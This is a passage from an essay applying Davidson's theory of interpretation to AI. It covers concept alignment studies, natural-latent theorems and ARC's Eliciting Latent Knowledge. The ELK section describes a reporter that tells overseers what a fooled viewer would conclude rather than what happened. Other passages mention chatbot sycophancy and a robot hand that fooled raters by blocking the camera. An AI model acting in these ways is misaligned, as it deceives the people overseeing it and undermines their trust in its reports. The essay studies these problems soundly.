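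Children favor shape when they learn a new name, so shape is an important feature to share. But shape and texture are only two of the features by which people group things. To compare groupings more broadly, researchers use an odd-one-out task. They show someone three objects, such as a cow, a horse and a kettle, and ask which is least like the other two. Nobody has to name a feature. Random guesses would agree with a person's choice a third of the time, and people agree with one another about two-thirds of the time.

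The main collection used for this purpose contains 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion groups of three. People have judged about 4.7 million of these groups, fewer than one in 200. Researchers use those judgements to find a few dozen dimensions, such as how closely an object is related to animals or food, that predict people's other choices.

In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues gave the task to language models. One model received verbal descriptions of the objects, and another received pictures. The researchers derived 66 dimensions for each model from 4.7 million of the models' judgements. Many of these dimensions were easy to interpret and resembled those behind people's choices. But the models relied more on what kind of thing an object is, while people combined that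 with how it looks.

Florian Mahner and colleagues found nearly the reverse in VGG-16, an older image classifier. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2025), they used the network to simulate odd-one-out choices and compared the dimensions behind its choices with people's. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while the network's depended much more on how things look. One of the network's dimensions seemed at first to be about animals, but it left out many animals and included many things that were not animals.

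That dimension resembles the disjunctive groupings that Ludwig uses against Davidson, such as "a rabbit or the grey cat from next door". An ordinary image classifier apparently grouped things in a similar way while labelling most photographs correctly, so Ludwig's examples may be less contrived than they seem, even though no human being would group things that way. Someone who watched the classifier sort a few dozen pictures might well have concluded that it was responding to animals.

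Researchers can also train a model to group things more as people do. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted one model to people's odd-one-out choices. They then used it to produce many human-like judgements and trained other vision models on these. To test the results, they collected new judgements from people, some about three quite different things and others about three things of a similar kind.

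For groups of quite different things, the models agreed with people about 36% to 57% of the time before this training and about 66% to 69% afterwards. People agreed with one another about 62% of the time. A model can do better than a person here because it learns what most people would say, while each person has some unusual opinions. For groups of similar things, the models also improved but still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

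So a system can now share people's rough groupings of everyday objects about as well as another person does, at least if its developers train it to. This is good evidence against the idea that machines are too unlike us to take part, but weaker evidence about which feature the person or the system is sorting by. Both can pick out the kettle from a cow and a horse, even if one is sorting by whether things are animals and the other by whether they have legs. To tell these apart, we would have to show them a table or a snake and compare their answers.

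### Participant or spectator?

A person and a robot in the same room can also observe each other. The robot's camera can show where she is looking or pointing, and she can see it stop or turn its head. If it regularly stops when somebody steps into its path, she will start to look around when it stops, much as a monkey takes cover when it hears another monkey's call. In a typed conversation, the person and the AI system receive only each other's words, so neither can check those words against what the other was facing when writing them.

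Today's systems communicate in the everyday sense, since they answer questions, explain what they meant and take back mistakes, but Davidson wanted more. In *Externalisms*, he suggested a sign that someone understands the difference between being right and agreeing with others: she is willing to change her mind because of what she has observed, not merely because others disagree with her.

Chatbots have sometimes failed this test. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five chatbots often gave up correct answers when a user just questioned them. We could test a current system by insisting, without giving a reason, that the plaster cow is real, and later showing it the seam or a real cow's breath on a cold morning. A good second participant would keep its opinion when we only insisted, but reconsider when we showed it something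 new. A system that always gave way would disagree with the woman only until she objected, so its disagreement would give her little reason to look again.

A system that sees and acts alongside people can therefore meet the demands for shared causes and mutual observation, and with suitable training it can largely meet the demand that it group things as people do. A text-only system meets none of these three demands in full. Both kinds of system can converse, but passing the test of changing its mind for good reasons would not prove that a system has the idea of being wrong. Davidson thought we couldn't define that idea in simpler terms, so he left no test that would settle whether a system has it.

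An AI system may have all the abilities of a participant and still be only a spectator. A system could use a camera above the field and a microphone by the gate to record every cow that passes and everything the woman and a farmer say to each other. It might predict when they will say "cow" better than either of them could. But they don't know it is there, so if it classifies the plaster cow differently, neither of them is surprised or looks again. The system is in the same position as Davidson when he watched the lionesses from a distance and had to rely on what caught his own attention.

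A language model that learns only from text is a more unusual kind of spectator, because it receives both sides of millions of conversations but never sees the things they are about, such as cows.

A spectator can still be a good interpreter. The woman and the farmer have talked to each other and so have already settled much of what they mean, which the system can learn from its recordings. Being a participant matters when a speaker hasn't settled what he means, as with Robinson and his plantains. A spectator can at most discover that his usage is undecided, but a participant who asks him about plantains may lead him to decide.

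## When must two models of the world contain the same object?

A world model is the stock of things, properties and regularities that someone uses to predict events. An interpreter who knows far more than a speaker might have a world model so different that nothing in it corresponds to what the speaker calls a cow. Some recent mathematical results give conditions under which two models must have something in common, however differently they work inside.

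A bent coin is the simplest case. We can't see the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads, but we can infer it from the tosses, so the bias is a latent variable in our model of the coin. If 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the bias is probably between 0.67 and 0.73.

Suppose Alice thinks a coin has a fixed bias, and at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob, who has never heard of biases, pictures each toss as drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one white ball and one black one. White means heads, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bob's urn holds 701 white balls out of 1,002, so he gives heads a probability of about 0.7 on the next toss, as does Alice. Only Alice's model contains a bias and only Bob's contains an urn, but the two models give every possible sequence of tosses exactly the same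 probability, so no experiment with the coin could favour one over the other.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to Quine. They ask when Alice can be certain that a latent variable in her model is also present, in some form, in Bob's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations that both of them make predictions about, such as two batches of 1,000 tosses, and let Λ be a latent variable. The answer depends on two conditions:

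- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In practice we may have to allow a little uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. H is the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

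Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. We can measure it in any sizeable part of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about how the molecules move in one corner from how they move in another.

Mediation is the same as screening off, which favoured the cow over the open gate but couldn't by itself exclude the image on one observer's retina. Redundancy excludes that image, because the other observer can't work it out from what he sees. So the two conditions together rule out many of the causes that Davidson used the common cause to rule out. But the mathematics doesn't require a second creature, since X₁ and X₂ could just as well be one person's observations on Monday and Tuesday.

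### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that if one variable, Λ, satisfies mediation and another, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other, and independent quantities can do that only if they are constant. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

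In the theorem on translation, we suppose that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Then Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. We have just proved the "if" part. The "only if" part holds because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more from it about X₂. So we must be able to work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each determines the other.

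Wentworth and Lorell work through the coin example with two batches of 1,000 tosses. Let Λ′ be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The result differs in the second batch less than 2% of the time, almost always because the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A thousand tosses locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so Λ′ is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possible biases. For those, the uncertainty is up to one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits overall.

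The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So the bias almost determines which side came up more often.

The same bound applies to Bob's urn. Once we know what is in the urn after the first batch, also knowing the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. The theorem therefore guarantees that we can tell from the urn's contents which side came up more often. It is the side whose colour is more common. Bob has no concept of a bias, but part of his model corresponds to Alice's thought that the coin favours heads.

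A good natural latent needs enough data. Wentworth and Lorell pointed out in an earlier post that two single tosses of a biased coin don't have one, because one toss gives too little information about the bias. Two quick glances into a field have the same problem. If an observer is right 90% of the time and a cow is there half the time, one report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there is a cow. Longer observation would reduce this if the observer's mistakes are independent of one another.

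### How much can two observers share?

Exact redundancy is rare outside textbooks. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an essay from June 2026, illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each see a single digit, 0 or 1. Normally they see the same digit, but 1% of the time Bob's is replaced by a random one. The information Alice's digit gives about Bob's falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits. But there is no longer anything informative that both can work out with certainty, because either of her digits can now occur with either of his.

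Its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, finds that more data doesn't completely solve this problem. If Alice and Bob each roll the same loaded die many times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's would double her data and halve the variance of her estimate. This would give her about half a bit of information, however many rolls she has already made. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.014 after 1,000 tosses and 0.010 after 2,000.

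According to the essay, two observers with different views never have exactly the same concept. This is true of the coin's bias to several decimal places. But it hardly matters to the belief that the coin favours heads, because the two batches agree on that more than 98% of the time. The missing half-bit matters only when the truth of a belief depends on a very small difference.

### When one of them knows more

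The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. It still holds if an interpreter knows what the coin is made of, who minted it and the history of gambling, as long as none of this changes her predictions about the tosses.

But usually it would change them. Suppose she has already tossed the coin a million times and knows that its bias is 0.7. She then learns almost nothing about the second batch from the first, so her model of the two batches doesn't need a latent variable.

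Two people's natural latents can differ greatly even when their predictions differ only slightly. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. A cable carries a random message of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the cable works and the message comes out unchanged. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and random noise comes out. Each gives the other's opinion a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, because she expects it to be present at both ends. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. On a standard measure of the difference between predictions, theirs differ by only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

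Some readers replied that this may be how concepts ought to behave. Bob would change his mind if he saw the first 60 bits come out as they went in, and one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject. That is a fair defence of Bob, but it doesn't assure us that a better-informed interpreter has the speaker's concepts, because the interpreter has seen the experiment and the speaker hasn't, so her concepts may have changed.

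Some of the guarantee remains. A commenter on *Natural Latents* suggested that an interpreter could begin with the speaker's predictions and then observe more. If the translation between their variables was exact at the start, it will stay exact, because what is certain stays certain when we learn more. Wentworth warned that an approximate translation might fail, since new evidence can make a very unlikely exception likely.

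The theorem also has a version based on the shortest description of the data rather than on probabilities. In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a customer in a foreign country points to a drink and asks for "one of those". If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by alcohol, the customer may want something blue and get something pink. But suppose both look for the shortest description that separates what drinks of one kind share from the details of each glass. If the drinks divide cleanly this way, the two will arrive at equivalent categories, provided they have observed the same drinks and use only background knowledge that each expects the other to have.

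A better-informed interpreter could therefore recover the guarantee by setting aside her extra knowledge and asking what someone who knew only what the speaker knows would predict. It is sensible to treat the gardener who can't see ultraviolet in a similar way. The interpreter would still have to find out what the speaker would predict, but she could learn a good deal about that by watching what surprises him.

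### Which of the variables is the belief about?

Even when the guarantee holds in full, it doesn't identify the object of a belief. Suppose a metallurgist explains the tosses by the size and position of a lead plug that might be inside the coin, and her expectations about plugs lead her to exactly the same predictions as Alice's. Her variable satisfies mediation, and she can calculate the bias from it, so her model contains everything Alice's does and something finer. When Alice says "This coin is loaded", her belief may be about the coin's tendency to land heads or about a weight inside it. The theorem allows both, but they aren't equivalent, because a coin can favour heads without containing a weight.

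The theorem also guarantees only that the speaker's variable is some function of the interpreter's, and that function may be clumsy. For example, what the trader calls jade may correspond to "nephrite or jadeite" in a mineralogist's model, which leaves open whether the trader has been mistaken about one of the two minerals. The theorem does not rule out Montminy's kind of reinterpretation either, because a variable for cows carries the same information as a variable for their births.

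The choice of observations matters too. If two people spend an hour looking at a good plaster cow from the gate, both will wrongly conclude that it is a cow. Their observations have in common that something in the field looks like a cow, but the woman's belief is about a cow, and is false. If one person looks at it and the other tries to milk it, only a real cow will pass both tests. As the commenter on *Natural Latents* noted, people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine.

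### Learning from two views

Research on neural networks makes this dependence on the choice of views more precise. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that receive two versions of each picture. The two versions share some of the factors behind the picture, such as the kind of object, but may differ in others, such as the lighting. Training rewards the network for giving both versions the same output and for spreading its outputs for different pictures as evenly as possible.

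With unlimited data, the output provably contains all the information about the shared factors and none about the others. If the output depended on the lighting, it would sometimes differ between the two versions. If it ignored a shared factor, the network would fail to use that factor to spread its outputs.

However, the network recovers the shared factors only up to a relabelling. Its output is h(c), where c is the true factors and h can be any smooth, invertible function. If the shared factors are a cow's height and length, the network may instead represent their sum and difference, from which we can calculate both. So the proof shows which information two views share, but not which features that information is about.

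It also assumes that each picture determines every factor that produced it. A photograph of a cow doesn't show the cow's far side, so real pictures meet this condition only roughly at best.

To see what networks learn in practice, the researchers rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, including a cow, a horse and a teapot, under coloured lights. They made the two versions of each picture by cropping it, distorting its colours, or both. The table shows how well they could read off three factors from the network's output. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would score about 0.14 for the kind of object and 0 for the colours.

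| How the two versions differed | Kind of object | Colour of object | Colour of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Distorted colours | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the colour of the background and nothing about the object. The two versions did share that colour, but it isn't what a person would say the picture was of. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the backgrounds no longer matched and the network learned to recognise the objects.

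In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to any number of views, each of which may reveal only some of the factors, as when an X-ray shows a broken bone and a blood test reveals an infection. They proved that a system can recover what each group of views shares, again only up to a relabelling. In their main example, four views depend on different selections from six factors. The first two views share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, but all four share only factors 1 and 2.

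A second observer therefore helps somewhat with the aspect problem. Two people who look at a cow share information about its colour and shape, but someone who feels the cow in the dark shares only the information about shape with them. Comparing what two lookers share with what a looker and a toucher share separates shape from colour. But one person who both looks and touches could make the same comparison, and neither method can separate features that always occur together.

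### Do separately trained networks converge?

The theorems give conditions under which two models must share something. We need experiments to find out how often real minds and machines meet those conditions. Wentworth is a leading defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the view that many different minds in the same environment will arrive at much the same concepts. *Natural Latents* offers some reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the least information that accounts for what two observations have in common, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. Babies also learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could refer to.

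The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have much stranger concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI system, but he expected larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's nature, such as "easy to understand". The theorem doesn't guarantee that such concepts will be shared, because what is easy depends on who is trying. But an interpreter who wants to predict which exam questions students will get wrong needs some variable for what students find hard, even if she finds nothing hard in that way herself.

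Most of the evidence comes from comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph of a cow and the sentence "a cow in a field" both depend on the same scene, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text may come to arrange things in the same way. One test is whether the same items are most alike in both networks' representations. Language models that were better at their own task matched vision models more closely on this test, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

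Researchers have since disagreed about what the networks share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) defends a more modest, "Aristotelian" view, on which networks are similar mainly in which items they place close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the scores are corrected, the similarity extends to the overall arrangement of items, but is considerably weaker when the test requires the distances to match. For example, two networks might both represent a cow as more like a horse than like a kettle, but differ in how much more.

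*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more critical. It compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On a common measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models scored 0.864, so training made them less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to the models' shared design and data. The models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and mainly in the early stages of processing. The paper compares this to mammals, whose brains detect edges in similar ways but use what they see very differently.

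This is a good reason not to treat a high similarity score as evidence of a shared world model. It is less convincing as an explanation of why vision and language models agree, because nothing in either network connects a photograph with its caption before training. Shared data could still explain much of that agreement, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the text.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. The networks need not be converging on reality itself. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses the idea that the usual training method favours simple internal structures. If it does, networks might agree partly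 for that reason.

Even if networks grow more alike as they improve, this is evidence only about how good models compare with each other. Two well-informed interpreters might agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a speaker who knows much less. Modern chemists agree about what water is, but that doesn't show that a diarist in 1750 had the same thing in mind.

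## Would a better-informed AI assign human beliefs different objects?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, took up this question because they expected some systems to know far more than their users. Those users would still need to ask what was going on and understand the answer. To answer a question such as "Is the diamond still there?", a system has to connect a human concept with something in its own world model, and it might choose the wrong thing.

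### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has many moving parts that can stop thieves, but they work together in ways too complicated for people to follow. People can only watch the vault through a camera, so they train a model, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. The system then searches for actions that lead to a video people would like.

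A video can appear to show the diamond sitting on its pedestal even if a thief has swapped the diamond for glass or put a picture in front of the lens. To predict such a video accurately, the predictor must somehow have represented the trick. The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions. They train it on simple situations where they are sure of the right answers.

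This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and reads off where it is. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think only of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator would find the diamond's coordinates and work out which description fits. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

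Both reporters output "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when the pedestal is empty. Their answers differ only when the trick is good enough to fool people, and the owners can't include such cases in the training data because they would mislabel them. If the owners mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better because it gives the same wrong answer.

This is again the choice between distal and proximal causes. The translator connects "The diamond is there" with the diamond, and the simulator connects it with the effect of a video on a viewer. Unlike Montminy's choice between bananas and stimulations from bananas, this one affects whether the sentence is true. When there is glass on the pedestal, the sentence is false on the translator's reading and true on the simulator's.

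The owners could install a second camera, much as Davidson added a second creature. That would rule out a reporter that relies on the first camera alone, but not one that works out what people would conclude from both. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might fool them all.

The owners' own belief is about the diamond, not the video. If a guard says "The diamond's there" and then learns about the glass, he takes it back, although the video hasn't changed. A capable system could know this about him. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the system understands the question, for instance because it can predict how people would explain their words. So the vault example shows that training a system on people's answers doesn't guarantee that its own answers are about the same things,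 but it doesn't show that a well-informed AI would mistake what human beliefs are about.

### Which translation is the right one?

Christiano and colleagues call a special case of this problem "ontology identification". In this case, the predictor and the people each make predictions from a network of variables, and we have to find out how the two networks correspond. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, described learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

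Better training answers help up to a point. Someone could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct answers. If the camera software has a hundred flaws and she exploits one of them, a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer will miss the trick, but a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks for all hundred will catch it. That second reporter will still fail if the system later exploits some fact about transistors that nobody knows.

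A more general objection is that if we judge a reporter only by its answers, any mapping that makes those answers true is as good as any other, and a large model has enough parts to supply many such mappings. One might connect "diamond" with something unrelated that happened to be in the vault whenever the diamond was. More examples would expose a coincidence like that, but not a reporter that first works out what people would say and then constructs a mapping to make it true. The arithmetical interpretation of the man who saw a snake raises the same difficulty.

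Christiano and colleagues therefore considered preferring some reporters to others because of how they work. The table gives five of their proposals.

| Prefer the reporter that | Why this might favour the translator | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| is simplest | The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | If the predictor is huge and thinks in terms of atoms, translating may be more complicated than simulating people |
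| computes least | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | In a huge predictor, even looking things up may take longer than simulating a person |
| relies on early steps of the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the whole video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the theft will happen |
| works with few other predictors | The translator depends on the details of this predictor, while the simulator needs only its videos | The simulator could check which predictor it is reading and talk nonsense if it is the wrong one |
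| is consistent across similar situations | The simulator reports an obvious theft but not an almost identical hidden one | The simulator might take the similar situations into account and adjust its answers |

Some of these proposals resemble the philosophers' rules. Simplicity plays the role that naturalness played for Lewis, and it raises the same question of whose terms to measure it in. A translation that is short in human terms may be very long when written in terms of atoms.

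The failures in the last column are less discouraging than they look, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in every case they could imagine and rejected a proposal if they could conceive of a single failure. They didn't show that real systems would become human simulators, and they thought that limiting computation deserved more research. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to distinguishing a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to. The approach looks for something unusual in how the model reaches its prediction.

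Recent work still assumes that part of the problem is solved. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions depend on other variables and affect them. It assumes that every question refers unambiguously to one variable in a language that the developers and the system share. It acknowledges that an advanced system may think about the world very differently, and asks what an honest answer would be to a question about something that matches nothing in the system's model.

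### Wanting things that may not exist

Wentworth raised a similar question about desires in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer rather than observe. You want your friend to be happy, not just to look happy. You may hope that someone who disappeared ten years ago is living a good life, although you will never find out. In Wentworth's terms, human values are a function of latent variables in people's world models.

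He imagines an AI system that tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds. They give low rankings to worlds where news photographs show mass graves, but don't notice killings that nobody photographed. The system might conclude that they mind killings only when they reach the news. This is the distance problem applied to desires, with the photograph as the nearer cause and the killings as the more distant one.

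A man who wants ghosts to be happy is a harder case. If the system uses his world model, it will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses its own, that model contains nothing his wish could be about. Convincing him that the ghosts are happy won't fulfill his wish, because he wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

Wentworth doesn't think every concept is like this. The word "tree" picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and we can learn something about one tree by studying another. An alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern because it helps with prediction. The theorems about natural latents are meant to establish exactly when two models must share such a pattern.

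The fact that ghosts don't exist is less of a problem for interpreting the man's beliefs than for fulfilling his desires. An interpreter can report that he believes in ghosts, add that he is wrong, and predict that he will leave food out for them, all without finding anything real that his belief is about. A historian can describe beliefs about phlogiston in the same way. But the man's wish can't come true as he states it, so someone who wants to help him would need to know why he has it. She can help if he mainly wants to honour his dead father, but not if he only cares about the ghosts themselves.

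### Modelling what people believe

People often train AI systems by rating what the systems do. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters saw only a video and sometimes gave high ratings when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the system treat such a rating as a judgement about what the rater believed had happened. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her high rating shows she likes grasping.

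They describe whatever happens by a list of features, each present to some degree. A person's beliefs are a second list, which gives the degree to which she thinks each feature is present. If R is how much she likes a feature, then

- the real value to her of what happened is the sum of (true degree × R) over all features; and
- her rating is the sum of (believed degree × R) over all features.

One of their examples, here with invented ratings, shows how the method works. A person rates two valid computer programs that have the same security hole. She misses the hole in program A and gives it 1, but notices it in program B and gives that program −4. If the system assumed that she had noticed everything, it couldn't explain why her ratings differ. Given what she noticed, it can work out that validity is worth 1 to her and a security hole −5. It should then treat program A as worth −4 to her,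 although she gave it 1.

If she had never noticed a security hole in any program, her ratings would be the same whether she hated such holes, liked them or didn't care. Lang and Forré call this the ambiguity that remains once we have all her ratings. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if we can get the true list of features for everything that might happen by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists she believes. So she can make mistakes, but she has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

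This supports the earlier conclusion that an interpreter should go by what the gardener who can't see ultraviolet takes to be there.

The system usually doesn't know which features a person thinks in terms of. Lang and Forré show that it can use its own features instead, as long as some linear translation makes each of her features a weighted sum of the system's. The translation must also match her beliefs, including her mistaken ones, but it only has to exist, so nobody has to write it down. If the ambiguity also disappears for the system's features, the system can work out what she values from her ratings.

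This result also matters for indeterminacy, because several sets of features may meet these conditions. A system could then give the person what she wants without settling which set is hers, so some uncertainty about what her beliefs are about would do no harm in practice.

However, Lang and Forré assume that a translation exists, which is the main thing in doubt when an AI has a very different world model. They support this assumption with research that has found many human concepts represented linearly inside large models. They also assume that people's values add up feature by feature and that the system can learn how a person would rate everything she observes.

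To apply the theory, they suggest using one large model to represent what happened and a modified version of it to represent what the person believes. The modified version might be the same model told to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it.

### "It's just a cold"

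A woman who has never heard of rhinoviruses has a runny nose and a sore throat. She tells a medical AI system, "It's just a cold." The system has tested a swab from her nose, and it can distinguish more than a hundred types of rhinovirus, the most common cause of colds, as well as dozens of other viruses.

#### The same object, described more fully

On one view, her belief is about a cold, and the system simply knows more about the cold than she does. It is like an astronomer who knows that Hesperus is a planet.

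The best evidence for this view is how she would respond to the facts. If the system tells her that she has a rhinovirus rather than another cold virus, she can still say she has a cold. If it tells her that she has influenza, she will probably say that it isn't just a cold after all. Her concept covers some infections and not others, and the system can learn that grouping even if it has never needed it.

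*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) is about what an AI's outputs mean, not what human beliefs are about, but it describes a similar step in the other direction. An AI studying a fall in life expectancy might identify a cause that fits none of our categories and shows up in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high pressure. People could still introduce a word for whatever the AI puts in that category. An AI could acquire the word "cold" from us by the same method.

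But the AI would have to learn what people would call a cold if they knew the relevant facts. If it learned only to call something a cold whenever people do, it would copy their mistakes, as the human simulator does.

#### Different objects, or several

On another view, the system will find that there is no such thing as "a cold", only many infections that people have lumped together. Jade similarly turned out to be two minerals. If each virus needs a different drug, the system has a good reason to treat them as different diseases.

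However, that is a reason to choose treatments by virus, not to change what the woman's belief is about. If the system reports that she believes she has rhinovirus A16, and the swab then shows A18, the system has to say that her belief was false, even though she couldn't have noticed this mistake and wouldn't think she had made one. Dividing up her belief by virus would be better only if she herself treated the difference as important. For example, she might insist that there is just one cold virus and that nobody catches it twice. Then no virus would fit everything she believes, and the system would have to decide which of her beliefs to preserve.

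Cappelen and Dever give a stronger reason to expect translation to fail. They think we might recognise that an alien was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. An AI might likewise find that none of its categories matched ours. But Cappelen and Dever also suggest ways to deal with this, such as looking for a similar concept or learning the new one, which the AI could also use.

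The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, is less optimistic about help from a far more intelligent system. He imagines people who serve ants by doing what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, people may take only actions that ants could recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead the infected ants away from the nest, but many colonies still die. In another version, people may do more, and a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what people do. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want here.

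Conitzer's example is persuasive about ants, which can't learn what an infection is, but the woman can learn what a virus is, and her reaction is evidence of what she meant. The comparison is more worrying when nobody could explain the difference to her. Conitzer himself suggests that many people who propose ways of aligning AI are thinking of systems less far above us than we are above ants.

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes a different way to give human categories priority. People would decide which lasting objects there are, and the machine would infer the events and processes those objects take part in. The rationale is that the machine's reasoning should answer to what people care about, not that machines are incapable of dividing up the world. This could be a sensible design rule, but deciding who should choose the categories from now on doesn't settle what the woman already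 meant by "cold".

#### No answer

Suppose the swab shows the virus that causes Covid-19, but the woman has only a runny nose. Some people would say that it isn't a cold after all, while others would say that, for them, it is just a cold. If her own answer depends on whether the system first tells her the name of the virus or that she will be well by Thursday, then her belief had not settled whether this illness counts as a cold. Knowing more virology wouldn't settle it, just as knowing more physics didn't settle which quantity Newton meant by "mass".

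The uncertainty about Covid-19 matters, but only in some cases. It is still settled that her belief covers the ordinary cold viruses and excludes pneumonia. We could also reinterpret her in Montminy's way and take "cold" to refer to the beginning of a cold, but that wouldn't change what a doctor should tell her.

### Would it help to look inside?

All of this evidence comes from what people say and do, but an interpreter might also look at what goes on inside them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts Davidson and Lewis on this point. Davidson's interpreter had to work from behaviour, while Lewis, replying to him in 1974, gave the interpreter all the physical facts about the speaker. Chalmers adds a version for AI, in which we work out what a system believes and wants from its computations and surroundings.

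He notes that most theories draw their evidence from information (what regularly accompanies an internal state), use (what the state causes), or both. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

Researchers can sometimes test both in a machine. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found patterns of activity that corresponded to the pieces on the board. When they changed the pattern for a black piece on one square into the one for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece there. So the pattern both corresponded to the piece and affected how the network played.

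Other results are less consistent. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But according to Chalmers, such a model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". So it would be misleading to say that the model believed the tower was in Rome in the way a person might.

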